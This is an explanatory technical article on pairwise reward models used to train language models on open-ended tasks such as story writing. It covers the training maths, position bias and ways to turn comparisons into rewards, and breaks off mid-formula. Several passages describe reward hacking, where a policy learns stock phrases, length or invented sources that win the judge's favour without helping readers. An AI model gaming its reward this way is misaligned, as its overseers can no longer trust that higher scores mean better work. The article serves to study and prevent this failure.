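# Pairwise reward models for open-ended tasks, and how they become unreliable as the policy is optimised

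## Training a language model on tasks with no checkable answer

A pairwise reward model takes two responses to the same prompt and outputs which is better, or the probability that the first is better. Developers use these models, usually called judges, to train language models on open-ended tasks such as writing a story, explaining an idea or counselling a patient. Responses to these tasks differ in quality, sometimes greatly, but no program can mark them right or wrong, so training uses the judge's output instead. The judge can become less reliable during training because the language model's responses change, and a judge that ranked the early responses well may rank later ones badly.

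A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, then learns to follow instructions from worked examples. Training on tasks with no checkable answer comes after these two stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, distinguishes training on preferences, which shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure, from training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer.

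### What a program can mark

One of Lambert's examples of a checkable task is adding up all the prime numbers below 20. The model can use any method, provided it puts the final number in an agreed place. A few lines of code then extract the number, compare it with 77, and return a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Programming tasks are similar. Unit tests run the model's function on inputs with known outputs, and the reward depends on whether the tests pass.

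A short story has no final answer that a program can extract and check. Lambert illustrates the difficulty with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which two leading models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, wrote in response to the same request in February 2025. One describes a bowl full of wonders in rhyming couplets, and the other plays on the folk belief that goldfish remember for only three seconds, so every lap of the bowl feels new. Readers can have good reasons to prefer either poem, and neither choice is a mistake. A program could check for rhyme, length or the word "goldfish", but a model trained on that check would learn to produce those features whether or not the poem was good.

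People can still compare the two poems, even if they could not have written either. In *Lecture 8*, which accompanies the textbook, Lambert observes that people and models can often tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) call this the generation-verification gap in *Rubric Curriculum RL* and use it to train models on creative writing and medical questions. Having people compare every response in a long training run would cost too much, so developers collect a limited number of comparisons and train a second model to predict which response people would prefer.

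A single training programme often includes both checkable and open-ended tasks. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open language model, describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and model-based verifiers for science and mathematics. For tasks with no checkable answer, a pairwise reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response and outputs its confidence that the new response is better.

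### The training loop

The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The policy is a probability distribution over responses, and training shifts that distribution round by round. In each round, a program draws a batch of prompts from a dataset, and the policy generates one or more responses to each prompt. Two responses to the same prompt usually differ because the policy samples its words at random from the probabilities it has learned. A checking program, a reward model or a judge then provides the reward. Finally, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make highly rated responses more probable and poorly rated ones less so, and the next round starts from the updated policy.

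Lambert gives the general shape of the last step as

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $\theta$ its parameters. The gradient on the right is the direction in which the parameters must move to make $y$ more probable. The number $\Psi$ sets how far they move, and a negative $\Psi$ reverses the direction. All information about quality enters through $\Psi$. If a reward model overrates a stock phrase, the update makes the stock phrase more probable, exactly as it would have done for a good sentence.

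The number of responses sampled per prompt varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a language model for mathematics, reports sampling 64 responses to each question. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies on two responses per prompt, with 192 prompts in a batch. In both cases the responses come from the current policy, so those rated in the 400th round come from a model that has been updated 399 times.

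### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a statistical model of comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each item $i$ a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. With $p_i = e^{r_i}$, the strengths become scores that can take any value, and the probability becomes

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{with } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

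Suppose one story scores 1.2 and another scores 0.2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the first story wins about 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

To train a reward model on this basis, developers take pairs in which an annotator chose one response, $y_c$, and rejected the other, $y_r$. They adjust the model to make the following loss small:

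$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).$$

If the annotator chose the story that scored 1.2, the loss is about 0.31. If the annotator chose the other story, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the scores towards the opposite order.

The formula assumes that a single number can capture everything that matters about a response. It cannot represent readers who prefer story A to story B, B to C, and C to A, because no three scores can fit all three preferences. Lambert doubts that real preferences meet the conditions that would justify a single score. Preferences change over time, depend on how someone frames the question, and mix helpfulness, tone, length and taste.

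### Two meanings of "pairwise"

The word "pairwise" attaches to two different kinds of reward model, and confusing them leads to misreadings of the evidence.

A scalar reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, a pairwise ranking loss, needs pairs only during training, and even then it scores each response separately. *GRAM* (2025), a paper on reward models that generalise across tasks, points out that the trained model is a scoring function that maps a prompt and one response to a single number. Scoring responses separately assumes that they do not interact. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) states this assumption for images: a preference depends only on the individual quality of each image.

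A pairwise reward model in the stricter sense takes both responses in a single input. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) sets the two types side by side, here with the letters used above:

$$R^{\text{point}}(x, y) = r, \qquad R^{\text{pair}}(x, y_1, y_2) = y^*,$$

where $y^*$ is the better response. The verdict on a story can now depend on its rival. If both stories end on the same twist, the comparison can turn on which one prepares it better. The price is that the model cannot rate a response on its own, and nothing in its design prevents the circular preferences that a scalar model rules out.

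Below, "judge" means any pairwise reward model, generative or not. Many judges are generative reward models, which are language models that give their verdict as text. Raychev and colleagues compare two kinds of generative judge. An answer-only judge reads the prompt and both stories and outputs the letter A or B. A thinking judge writes out some reasoning before it outputs the letter.

Much of the research on how reward models fail as a policy is trained against them concerns scalar models, the most common type, which give each response a single score. Pairwise judges share one weakness with scalar models, because both learn from a finite set of comparisons and must extrapolate beyond it. But pairwise judges read both responses together, so they may not have the failures caused by reducing quality to one score.

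### How ratings change the policy

Two algorithms for the final step of the loop appear throughout the research on judges, and both are usually used with a limit on how much the policy can change.

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath*. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, and each response $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. Its advantage, the number that plays the part of $\Psi$, is its distance from the group's average in units of the group's standard deviation:

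$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

In GRPO, four stories with rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 have advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the best story more probable and the worst less probable. Rewards of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation makes a trivial spread count as much as a wide one. GRPO also requires a number for every response, which a pairwise judge does not directly provide.

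Online direct preference optimisation, or online DPO, can use a verdict as it stands. The policy writes two responses, the judge picks a winner $y^+$ and a loser $y^-$, and the update reduces

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, often a copy of the policy from before training. This is the Bradley–Terry loss again. In place of a reward model's score stands $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy has made a response than the reference model does. Ordinary DPO works through a fixed set of pairs, whereas the online version draws fresh pairs from the current policy at every step. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision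 Tasks* (2024) describes an early form by Guo and colleagues, in which a language model took over the human annotator's job during training. Because only the winner's identity enters the formula, a narrow win has the same effect as a rout.

The restraint is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In the standard form that Lambert gives, training seeks the policy that maximises

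$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small one lets it change more to increase reward. The original GRPO includes the penalty in the loss, and *DeepSeekMath* set its weight at 0.04. Online DPO has no separate penalty term because its loss includes the comparison with the reference model.

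Some developers drop the penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits it from a GRPO variant for mathematics so that the policy explores more widely. The only reward there is for a correct answer, which leaves less for the policy to exploit as it moves away from the reference model. The case for keeping the penalty is stronger with a learned judge, although it penalises any move away from the reference model, whether the result is better stories or tricks that exploit the judge.

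### What it means for a judge to degrade

Researchers usually test a judge by its static accuracy, meaning how often it agrees with the labels on a fixed set of response pairs. This doesn't measure how the judge performs during training, when the responses keep changing. Experiments therefore add a gold evaluator, a stronger or separate judge whose verdicts the researchers treat as the truth. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the gold evaluator's score falls, the policy has been overoptimised. The cause is often reward hacking, in which the policy learns patterns that raise the reward without helping the reader. In such results, "degrading" can refer to any of four processes.

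In the most familiar case, the judge's parameters are frozen while the policy changes, so the policy comes to write responses unlike those in the judge's training data. Researchers call this growing difference distribution shift. Raychev and colleagues warn that even their gold evaluator's agreement with labels on human-written stories does not establish that its preferences are reliable on later, machine-written ones. Motwani and colleagues similarly warn that a policy can overfit to a judge that applies a rubric, a written list of criteria, because the judge stays the same. For scalar reward models, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe how further optimisation beyond a certain KL divergence from the reference model can leave true performance flat or make it worse.

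A judge may also lose the ability to tell good responses apart, even when nothing about them is strange. Scores that were once widely spread bunch together, and their order becomes increasingly random. This is especially harmful under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the remaining differences, including noise, to the same scale as before. *Open Rubric System* (2026) argues that scoring responses one at a time limits how finely a reward can discriminate, and proposes pairwise comparison as a way past that limit. It leaves open how finely a pairwise judge can distinguish between two accomplished stories.

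The judge's own training can cause problems before policy training begins. Raychev and colleagues trained their thinking judges with GRPO and rewarded only correct verdicts, not the reasoning that preceded them. A judge could in principle stay accurate while its reasoning became perfunctory. There is little direct evidence that this happens. The closest finding is that judges from the middle of this training sometimes produced better policies than later versions with higher static accuracy. Emptier reasoning in the later judges would explain that, but so would overfitting to the human-written stories in the training set.

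Finally, developers can update the judge during the run. *DeepSeekMath* tried this with a scalar reward model, because an old reward model may no longer be adequate for the current policy. Its iterative version of GRPO retrains the reward model on the policy's latest responses, mixed with 10 per cent of older data, and then resumes training the policy. A higher score after such an update may reflect a better policy or a more lenient reward model, and developers cannot tell which from the score alone. Mathematics still provides a fixed standard, because the labels for the reward model's training data came from checking answers by rule. No such rule exists for stories, so fresh labels must come from people, a stronger model or the judge itself. If they come from the judge, it and the policy can drift together towards a taste that no reader shares.

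## How a pairwise judge is built and trained

A judge usually starts as a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers write a prompt containing the task and two responses, then train the model until its verdicts match a set of labels. The form of the verdict and the source of the labels affect which qualities the judge rewards when developers later use it to train the policy.

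### One judgement, from input to output

Raychev and colleagues use a short prompt for judging stories. In it, they tell the judge that two AI models replied to the same instruction and ask which reply fulfils it better. The prompt then gives the instruction, the two stories labelled A and B, and a request to answer with only one letter. It doesn't describe what makes a story good, so the judge's standard has to come from its training.

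A language model gives every token in its vocabulary (a word or a fragment of one) a number called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. Developers can let the model use these probabilities to pick a letter, A or B, which gives only the winner, or they can read the probabilities of the two verdict tokens, which also give a margin. If A has a logit of 2.0 and B has 0.9, the probability of A, counting only those two tokens, is $\sigma(2.0 - 0.9)$, or about 0.75.

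*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung et al., 2024) describes both answer-only and thinking judges. In one example, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark." Response B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. An untrained model, asked to reason before choosing, considered helpfulness, depth and level of detail, and picked B because it contained more. The trained judge also noted that A lacked detail, but it counted the animals and picked A because B had named three.

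A judge that reasons before giving its verdict can give different verdicts on the same pair, because its reasoning varies between attempts. Mahan and colleagues therefore sampled 32 judgements per pair and took the majority. The share of votes can also serve as a probability, so 24 votes out of 32 become 0.75. Voting raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on held-out pairs from the judge's training dataset and by 3.8 points on RewardBench, a separate benchmark, but used 32 times the compute.

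ByteDance used an answer-only judge for *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a reasoning model trained on creative writing, translation and role-play as well as mathematics and code. The judge follows the design in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025). It answers whether one response is better than the other, and the probability of "yes" or "no" becomes the reward. The prompt can include a special rule if the task needs one. *Seed1.5-Thinking* reports that this made training more stable when checkable and open-ended tasks shared a run, possibly because comparisons produce fewer outlier scores. That explanation is plausible, since a probability stays between 0 and 1, while a scalar reward model's score has no limits.

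### Learning from verdicts

Training an answer-only judge is simple. Each example contains a prompt $x$, two responses and the correct letter $I$, and training reduces

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(I \mid x, y_1, y_2).$$

A judge that gives the correct letter a probability of 0.75 has a loss of 0.29, and one that gives it 0.25 has a loss of 1.39.

Thinking judges are harder to train because preference datasets contain verdicts but seldom the reasoning behind them. One approach is to let the model write its own reasoning, keep the attempts that end in the correct verdict, and train the model to imitate them. Mahan and colleagues found that this made almost no difference to their 8-billion-parameter judge, which agreed with 67.75 per cent of the held-out labels before training and 67.4 per cent after. Accuracy rose to 73.9 per cent when they also used the failed attempts, with a DPO loss that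 made reasoning behind correct verdicts more probable and reasoning behind wrong ones less probable. Imitation matched that result when the reasoning came from a model that had been given the correct verdict, but the resulting judge did worse on RewardBench than the model before training.

Raychev and colleagues also gained most by training on failures, using a different model and different labels. Their 4-billion-parameter judge started at 60.0 per cent. Imitating its own successful reasoning raised its score to 60.7 per cent, imitating a larger model's reasoning raised it to 64.7 per cent, and GRPO, which also trains on failures, raised it to 83.2 per cent.

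### A graded reward: NVIDIA's judge

A correct-or-incorrect reward treats a small mistake like a large one. NVIDIA used a finer measure for the judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), its technical report on an open language model. The judge began as Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, an open reasoning model with 235 billion parameters. It reads the conversation so far, the user's new request and two candidate responses, then reasons about each response's strengths and weaknesses. It gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and gives the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first response is far superior) to 6 (the second response is far superior). The ranking scale has no middle value, so the judge cannot rank the responses as equal.

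NVIDIA trained the judge with GRPO, sampling eight judgements for each of 128 prompts per batch. Each judgement earned the reward

$$R = -\big(|\hat h_1 - h_1| + |\hat h_2 - h_2| + |\hat q - q| + 10\,m\big).$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the labelled helpfulness scores, $q$ is the labelled ranking, and a hat marks the judge's prediction. The term $m$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA gave the ranking error and each helpfulness error a weight of 1 and the format term a weight of 10, so a formatting error lowers the reward as much as being ten points out on the helpfulness scores. Only a perfect judgement gets the maximum reward of 0.

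Suppose the labels give the first response a 4, the second a 2, and the pair a ranking of 2. Three possible judgements would earn these rewards:

| Helpfulness scores | Ranking | Errors | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 2 | 0 + 1 + 0 | −1 |
| 5 and 2 | 1 | 1 + 0 + 1 | −2 |
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 1 + 2 + 3 | −6 |

The second judgement picks the right winner but exaggerates the margin. The third picks the wrong winner and loses three times as much as the second. A judgement with the same scores as the first row but in an invalid format would receive a reward of −11.

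Because the reward penalises absolute error, it may not favour a firm verdict over a hedged one when the labels vary. If pairs of a certain kind have a ranking label of 2 half the time and 5 the other half, every prediction from 2 to 5 has the same average penalty of 1.5. The formula also has no term for internal consistency. A judge that scores the first response higher but ranks the second one ahead is penalised only for the distance between each number and its label.

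### What the labels record

NVIDIA took its training pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset, votes on the public model-comparison site LMArena, and synthetic examples about safety. The HelpSteer3 data, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), contains 40,476 samples, of which 46 per cent are general requests and the rest cover science, code and languages other than English. For each prompt, two of 17 language models each wrote a response. Three to five people then independently compared the pair on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but not use language models.

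To filter out disagreement, Wang's team then kept the three ratings closest to one another, and dropped the sample if even those were more than two points apart. For example, ratings of −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3 would be reduced to −2, −2 and −1, which average −1.67 and round to −2. A sample rated −2, +1 and +1 would be dropped. A sample rated −1, +1 and +1 would be kept, but its average would round to 0, and the team left such ties out of reward-model training.

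After this filtering, agreement between annotators was high, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Wang's team attributes part of that figure to the filtering. They took wide disagreement as a sign that a task was too subjective or that someone had missed something important. Filtering out disagreement is a sensible way to remove mistakes on coding questions, but when two stories divide readers, that disagreement may be the most accurate label available, and the filtering removes it from the judge's training data.

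Labels can also carry unintended preferences. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar model on the English samples and tested it on pairs in which one response contained an error. It picked the better response 84.6 per cent of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8 per cent of the time when the worse one was wordier. The accuracy of a model trained on the multilingual samples fell only from 84.7 to 78.3 per cent, so the choice of training pairs strongly affected how much length mattered.

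*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), the main dataset for judging fiction, takes its labels from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in reply to a shared prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. In each pair, the story with more upvotes counts as the better one. The training set has 43,827 pairs from before 2023, and the test set has 2,480 pairs from after that.

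Raw votes are a poor measure of quality, so the dataset keeps only pairs in which both stories have at least 10 upvotes and the winner leads by at least a quarter of its own total. The winner must also have appeared later, so that extra time on the page cannot explain its lead. Winners were longer in about 65 per cent of the remaining pairs, so Fein's team removed pairs until length favoured neither side.

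These filters mattered more than the amount of data. A small model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at 65 per cent accuracy on the test set. A model trained on 1.03 million pairs with the timing rule but no length balancing reached 70 per cent and usually favoured the longer story. With all the filters, the best of the trained models reached 78 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest judge without special training.

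The labels are still indirect. Raychev and colleagues point out that they come from vote counts, and that nobody compared the two stories side by side. A voter may have read only one of them. The votes also reflect the taste of one forum. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs closely and found that the winners often had a surprising twist or a clever punchline. A judge that learns this taste may undervalue a quiet story that other readers would admire.

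Fein's team tested whether the learned preferences carry over to machine-written fiction. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote stories for 40 prompts, and a trained scalar model ranked the 64 stories for each prompt. When 46 crowd workers compared the highest- and lowest-ranked stories, they tended to agree with the model's ranking. This was a fairly easy test, because the best and worst of 64 stories are likely to differ more than two random ones.

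### Position bias

Many judges favour the first response, or the second, regardless of content. Xu and colleagues trace this position bias to the pretrained model the judge starts from. The bias matters most when the two responses are close in quality.

Suppose a judge prefers story Y to story Z by 0.4 logits, and whichever story comes first gains an extra 1.0. The judge gives Y a probability of $\sigma(0.4 + 1.0)$, or 0.80, when Y comes first, but only $\sigma(0.4 - 1.0)$, or 0.35, when Z does. It therefore picks whichever story comes first, and a developer who checks only one order cannot detect this.

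Developers reduce the bias during training by showing the judge every pair in both orders. NVIDIA did this for its judge, as did Raychev and colleagues for their gold evaluator, turning 21,000 pairs into 42,000 examples. Xu and colleagues put both orders in the same batch and added a penalty for inconsistency. The penalty is the squared difference between the probabilities the judge gives, in each order, that the same response is better. For Y and Z that is $(0.80 - 0.35)^2$, or about 0.20. They multiply it by a weight of 0.1, kept small so that some difference between the positions could remain.

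The other remedy is to show the judge both orders when using it. Xu and colleagues average the two probabilities, which gives Y about 0.58 in the example and recovers the correct winner. If the two responses are identical, the average is exactly 0.5, however strong the bias. A judge that outputs only a letter provides no probabilities to average. Raychev and colleagues instead add up the two verdicts and discard the pair if they cancel, so Y and Z would contribute nothing to training. Discarding protects the policy from arbitrary verdicts, but it also removes the closest comparisons, which become more common as the policy's responses grow alike. The method also has a loophole, because an unreadable verdict counts as zero and the other verdict can then decide the pair alone.

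### A consistency bonus that cancels out

Raychev and colleagues tried rewarding their thinking judges for consistency across the two orders during training. Each correct verdict earned 1 and each wrong verdict earned 0. If the majority of verdicts was correct in both orders, each correct verdict earned 2 instead of 1.

The bonus had no effect on what the judges learned. For example, if six of eight judgements on one pair in one order are correct, the rewards without the bonus have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. After GRPO standardises them, each correct judgement has an advantage of $(1 - 0.75)/0.433$, or 0.58, and each wrong one has $-0.75/0.433$, or −1.73. With the bonus, each correct judgement gets a reward of 2, so the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.866. The advantages are $(2 - 1.5)/0.866$ and $-1.5/0.866$, which are again 0.58 and −1.73.

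The same thing happens for any multiplier. If $a_i$ is 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for a wrong one, and the bonus multiplies every reward in the group by $c$, then

$$\frac{c\,a_i - c\,\bar a}{c\,s_a} = \frac{a_i - \bar a}{s_a},$$

where $\bar a$ and $s_a$ are the mean and standard deviation without the bonus. In practice GRPO adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is very slightly inexact. The raw rewards still rise when a judge becomes more consistent, so a chart of average reward would suggest that the bonus was working. For this reason Raychev and colleagues do not credit it with any of the gains from GRPO.

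When rewards are divided by the group's standard deviation, a bonus affects training only if it changes the relative rewards within the group. One could match each judgement with a single judgement of the swapped pair and reward it only if both are correct, so that some correct judgements in a group would earn more than others. Leaving out the division would also preserve the effect of the doubled reward, giving larger updates for pairs that the judge handles consistently.

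### Whether comparing is better than scoring

Xu and colleagues argue that comparing two responses is easier than scoring one. A scalar model has to place every response to every prompt on one scale, so that a score of 3 means the same for a limerick as for a eulogy. A pairwise judge only has to decide which of two limericks is better. They expect pairwise judging to help when responses drift away from the training data, because the judge has no absolute scale that could become miscalibrated.

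A second argument for pairwise judges is that they can represent preferences that a Bradley–Terry model cannot. For example, one reader might rank three stories A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three readers then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preference is circular, or intransitive, even though each reader is consistent. No set of three scores can reproduce this pattern, so the best a Bradley–Terry model can do is score the stories equally and predict 50 per cent for each comparison. A pairwise judge can predict the correct figure of 67 per cent.

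Scores can misrepresent preferences even when those preferences are not circular. If A beats B in 70 per cent of comparisons and B beats C in 70 per cent, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that A beats C in about 84 per cent. Readers may prefer A to C only 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because A and C excel in different ways. Mahan and colleagues present avoiding this constraint as the core of their method, which models the preference between two responses without assuming that either has a score.

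There is little evidence so far that pairwise judges have a practical advantage over scalar models. On LitBench, the best scalar model and the best answer-only judge both reached 78 per cent. In the experiments of Mahan and colleagues, scalar and pairwise models trained on the same general-purpose data both scored about 73 to 74 per cent on held-out pairs. The generative judges did better on unfamiliar data, but PairRM, an older pairwise model that does not generate text, did not. This suggests that the gain came more from the language model's existing abilities than from comparing responses.

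These datasets can hardly show the benefit of representing circular preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. LitBench orders stories by upvotes, and ranking stories by a single number cannot produce a circle. HelpSteer3 has only two responses per prompt, and a circle requires at least three. A judge trained on either dataset may still give circular verdicts on new responses, but its training labels cannot show whether those verdicts reflect real taste or mistakes.

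### What the theory proves

A recent theoretical result appears to settle the matter in favour of pairs, but it addresses a narrower question. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, ask when a pairwise loss helps to train a scalar model on numerical labels. Both of the methods they compare learn a function $f(x, y)$ that scores one response at a time. For responses with labels $r_1, r_2, \dots$ to the same prompt, the pointwise method reduces the squared errors $(f(x, y_j) - r_j)^2$. The pairwise method reduces the squared errors in the differences,

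$$\big[(f(x, y_j) - f(x, y_k)) - (r_j - r_k)\big]^2.$$

The main assumption is that the true reward has the form $r^*(x, y) = f^*(x, y) + b^*(x)$, where $f^*$ is a function the model can learn and $b^*$ can be any function of the prompt alone. Suppose two stories for a comic prompt are labelled 8 and 7, and two for a tragic prompt are labelled 4 and 3. The pointwise method has to fit the four-point gap between the prompts, and if the model cannot represent that gap, its scores for individual stories become less accurate. The pairwise method fits only the difference between stories for the same prompt, which is 1 in both cases, so the gap between prompts does not affect it.

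For a model that chooses among a finite number $K$ of candidate functions, the paper bounds the error in comparing responses to the same prompt. With constant factors simplified, the bounds are

$$\text{pointwise: } 2\varepsilon + \left(\frac{F^2 + F R}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right)\log\frac{K}{\delta}, \qquad \text{pairwise: } \left(\frac{F^2}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2 + F R}{N}\right)\log\frac{K}{\delta}.$$

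$N_x$ is the number of prompts and $N$ the total number of labelled responses. $F$ limits the size of the candidate functions, $R$ limits the size of the labels, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best available function, which more data does not reduce. The pairwise bound has no $\varepsilon$ term, and its $R$ term falls faster as the number of responses per prompt grows. In a case constructed in the paper, the pointwise method keeps choosing worse responses than it could, while the pairwise method almost certainly chooses the best ones once there are enough prompts.

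For linear models, which score a response by a weighted sum of its features, training on differences between responses is not always better than training on absolute labels. Taking differences removes the error due to the prompt, but it can increase the variance of the estimate. If the sampled responses to a prompt rarely differ in the features that matter, their differences contain little information, and the absolute labels are more useful. Lee and colleagues found both outcomes in simulations. They also trained linear models on language-model responses to 800 prompts, with labels from three existing reward models. The pairwise loss did significantly better once each prompt had at least 64 labelled responses. With 512, it reduced regret (the reward lost by not choosing the best response) by 9.7 to 24 per cent.

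These results support training on differences, but they do not show that a judge should read two responses together, because both methods produce an ordinary scalar model. The theory also assumes that every response has a true numerical reward, which rules out circular preferences. The proofs do not cover even the Bradley–Terry loss, which the paper leaves to future work.

### The price of comparison

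A scalar model needs about as much computation as generating a single token, while a judge that writes out its reasoning may generate hundreds. Wang and colleagues said such a judge needs more than a hundred times as much computation for one judgement, before any voting, and concluded in May 2025 that generative reward models were much less practical for training policies. Their best generative models were only slightly more accurate, scoring 84.2 per cent on RM-Bench and 75.1 per cent on JudgeBench, two benchmarks that mostly test correctness, against 82.4 and 73.7 per cent for their best scalar models. The comparison is imperfect because the two types started from different language models. NVIDIA, where Wang's team worked, nevertheless used its 235-billion-parameter thinking judge to train a policy later that year. Answer-only judges avoid most of the extra computation because they write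 one token, but they must still read two responses, usually in both orders.

Pairwise comparison also provides no absolute measure of quality. Story A can have a 0.75 probability of beating story B whether both are excellent or both are dreadful. If a judge only compares a policy's responses with one another, their average win rate is always one half, even if the policy is improving or getting worse, because every win is another response's loss. NVIDIA's helpfulness scores from 1 to 5 restore some of this information, but the judge assigns them after reading both responses, so the same story could earn a 4 beside a weak story and a 3 beside a strong one.

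## Turning comparisons into a reward

GRPO needs a reward for every response, but a verdict that story A is better than story B does not assign a reward to either story. Developers therefore have to decide which responses the judge compares and how to combine the results. StepFun and Shopee compare each response with a fixed reference. NVIDIA has arranged responses in a circle and compared neighbours for one model, and compared every pair for another.

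Cost limits the choice. If the policy writes $N$ responses to a prompt, the main schemes need these numbers of comparisons, or matches:

| Scheme | Matches for $N$ responses | Matches for 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Each response against a fixed reference | $N$ | 16 |
| Each response against one member of its group | $N - 1$ | 15 |
| Every pair | $N(N-1)/2$ | 120 |
| A circle of neighbours | $N$ | 16 |
| Random pairs | $N/2$ | 8 |
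| One knockout tournament | $N - 1$ | 15 |

Judging every match in both orders to offset position bias doubles all these figures, so the circle needs 32 judgements and the full set of pairs needs 240.

### A fixed reference

In the simplest scheme, developers prepare one reference response per prompt before training, and the judge compares each new response with it. *Step 3.5 Flash* converts the judge's confidence that the new response wins into a Bradley–Terry win rate and uses it as the reward. It samples eight responses to each of 512 prompts, so one round takes 4,096 comparisons when the judge sees each pair in only one order.

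StepFun controls length by lowering the judge's confidence in long responses before the conversion. If $c$ is the confidence, on a scale where 0 means an even match, and $p$ is the penalty, the reward has roughly the form

$$R = \sigma(c - p).$$

With $c = 1$ and $p = 0.4$, the reward drops from 0.73 to 0.65. With $c = 4$ and the same $p$, it drops only from 0.98 to 0.97. A penalty in this position lowers the reward most in close matches, and it cannot push the reward below zero.

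A response with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language gets a reward of zero, regardless of how it compares with the reference. Without this rule, a response that invents a source could still earn a high reward by beating a dull reference.

*Each Prompt Matters* (2025), the online retailer Shopee's report on its model CompassMax-V3-Thinking, describes a coarser reward. Shopee's judge reasons about the two responses and then labels the new one better, worse or tied. The new response earns 1 if it is better or tied and 0 if it is worse. Shopee introduced the three labels because its scalar reward models sometimes gave responses near the group average an advantage with the wrong sign. After Shopee added 6,000 tied pairs to the judge's training data, the judge recognised 98.8 per cent of ties in Shopee's own tests, compared with 51.2 per cent for an earlier scalar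 model.

With a binary reward, every response in a group can receive the same score, which leaves GRPO with no differences to learn from. If each response has a 90 per cent chance of at least matching the reference, all eight responses in a group will do so 43 per cent of the time. At a 99 per cent chance, this rises to 92 per cent. Shopee reduced the share of groups with identical rewards across its tasks by 17 per cent by sampling more responses per prompt. After further changes to the rewards, about 5 per cent of groups still had no variation. A win rate like StepFun's seldom produces exact ties, but it levels off near 1 as the policy surpasses the reference.

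### A reference from the policy's own group

A reference from the current policy cannot fall behind it. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Writing-Zero* to train models for creative writing, mostly in Chinese. They decided against keeping the best response from an earlier round as the reference because the policy would soon surpass that too.

Their algorithm, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), picks one response at random from the group. The judge compares it with each of the others, writing out principles and a critique before giving both responses a score from 0 to 10. If $S_i$ is the score of response $i$ and $S_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's score in the same match, the reward is

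$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S_i > S_{\text{ref}} \text{ in every vote,} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

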